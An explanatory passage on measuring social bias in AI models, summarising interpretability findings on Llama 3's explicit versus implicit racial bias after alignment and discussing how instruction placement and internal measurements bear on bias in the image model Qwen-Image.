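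Looking inside a model can explain why a correction works on one test and fails on another. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B with and without alignment, the later training that teaches a model to behave acceptably. Alignment cut the model's agreement with openly racist associations from 49.6 to 8.1 percent. But when the model had to pair the words "black" and "white" with other words, the share of biased answers rose from 64.1 to 91.4 percent, where 50 percent would be unbiased.

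To find out why, Sun and colleagues took the internal activity for "black" or "white" from a pairing task in a smaller version of Llama 3 and inserted it into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or color. In the aligned model, this pushed the answer toward color. They suggest that the model didn't treat the task as being about race, so its safety training had no effect. When they replaced the activity with activity from a prompt clearly about race, biased answers fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent.

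The same evidence raises a doubt about the pairing task, because if the model reads "black" as a color, its answers may partly reflect the ordinary use of dark and light to mean bad and good. With names such as DeShawn and Jake, only 38.5 percent of the aligned model's answers were biased against Black people, below the unbiased level. An output test alone wouldn't have shown that the task measured different things with the words than with the names.

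Researchers could ask similar questions about image models. In the prompt "a mover helping with relocation, avoid stereotypes", the instruction comes last. Qwen-Image's encoder processes text from left to right, so the instruction can't change the vector for "mover" and can only have an effect through the vectors for later words. An instruction placed before the request could change that vector, and a tester could measure by how much. Comparing the two positions over many pictures would show whether changing the vector for "mover" makes the correction transfer better.

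Internal measurements can mislead too. Removing Qwen-Image's usual system prompt weakened the link between occupations and gender in the encoder but barely changed the pictures. A remaining association isn't always a fault. Bai and colleagues point out that a model with no trace of a stereotype might be unable to recognize one, and Sun and colleagues reduced bias by making their model more aware of race. Outsiders can't make these measurements on models with private weights, such as GPT Image 2, so they have to rely on the pictures.
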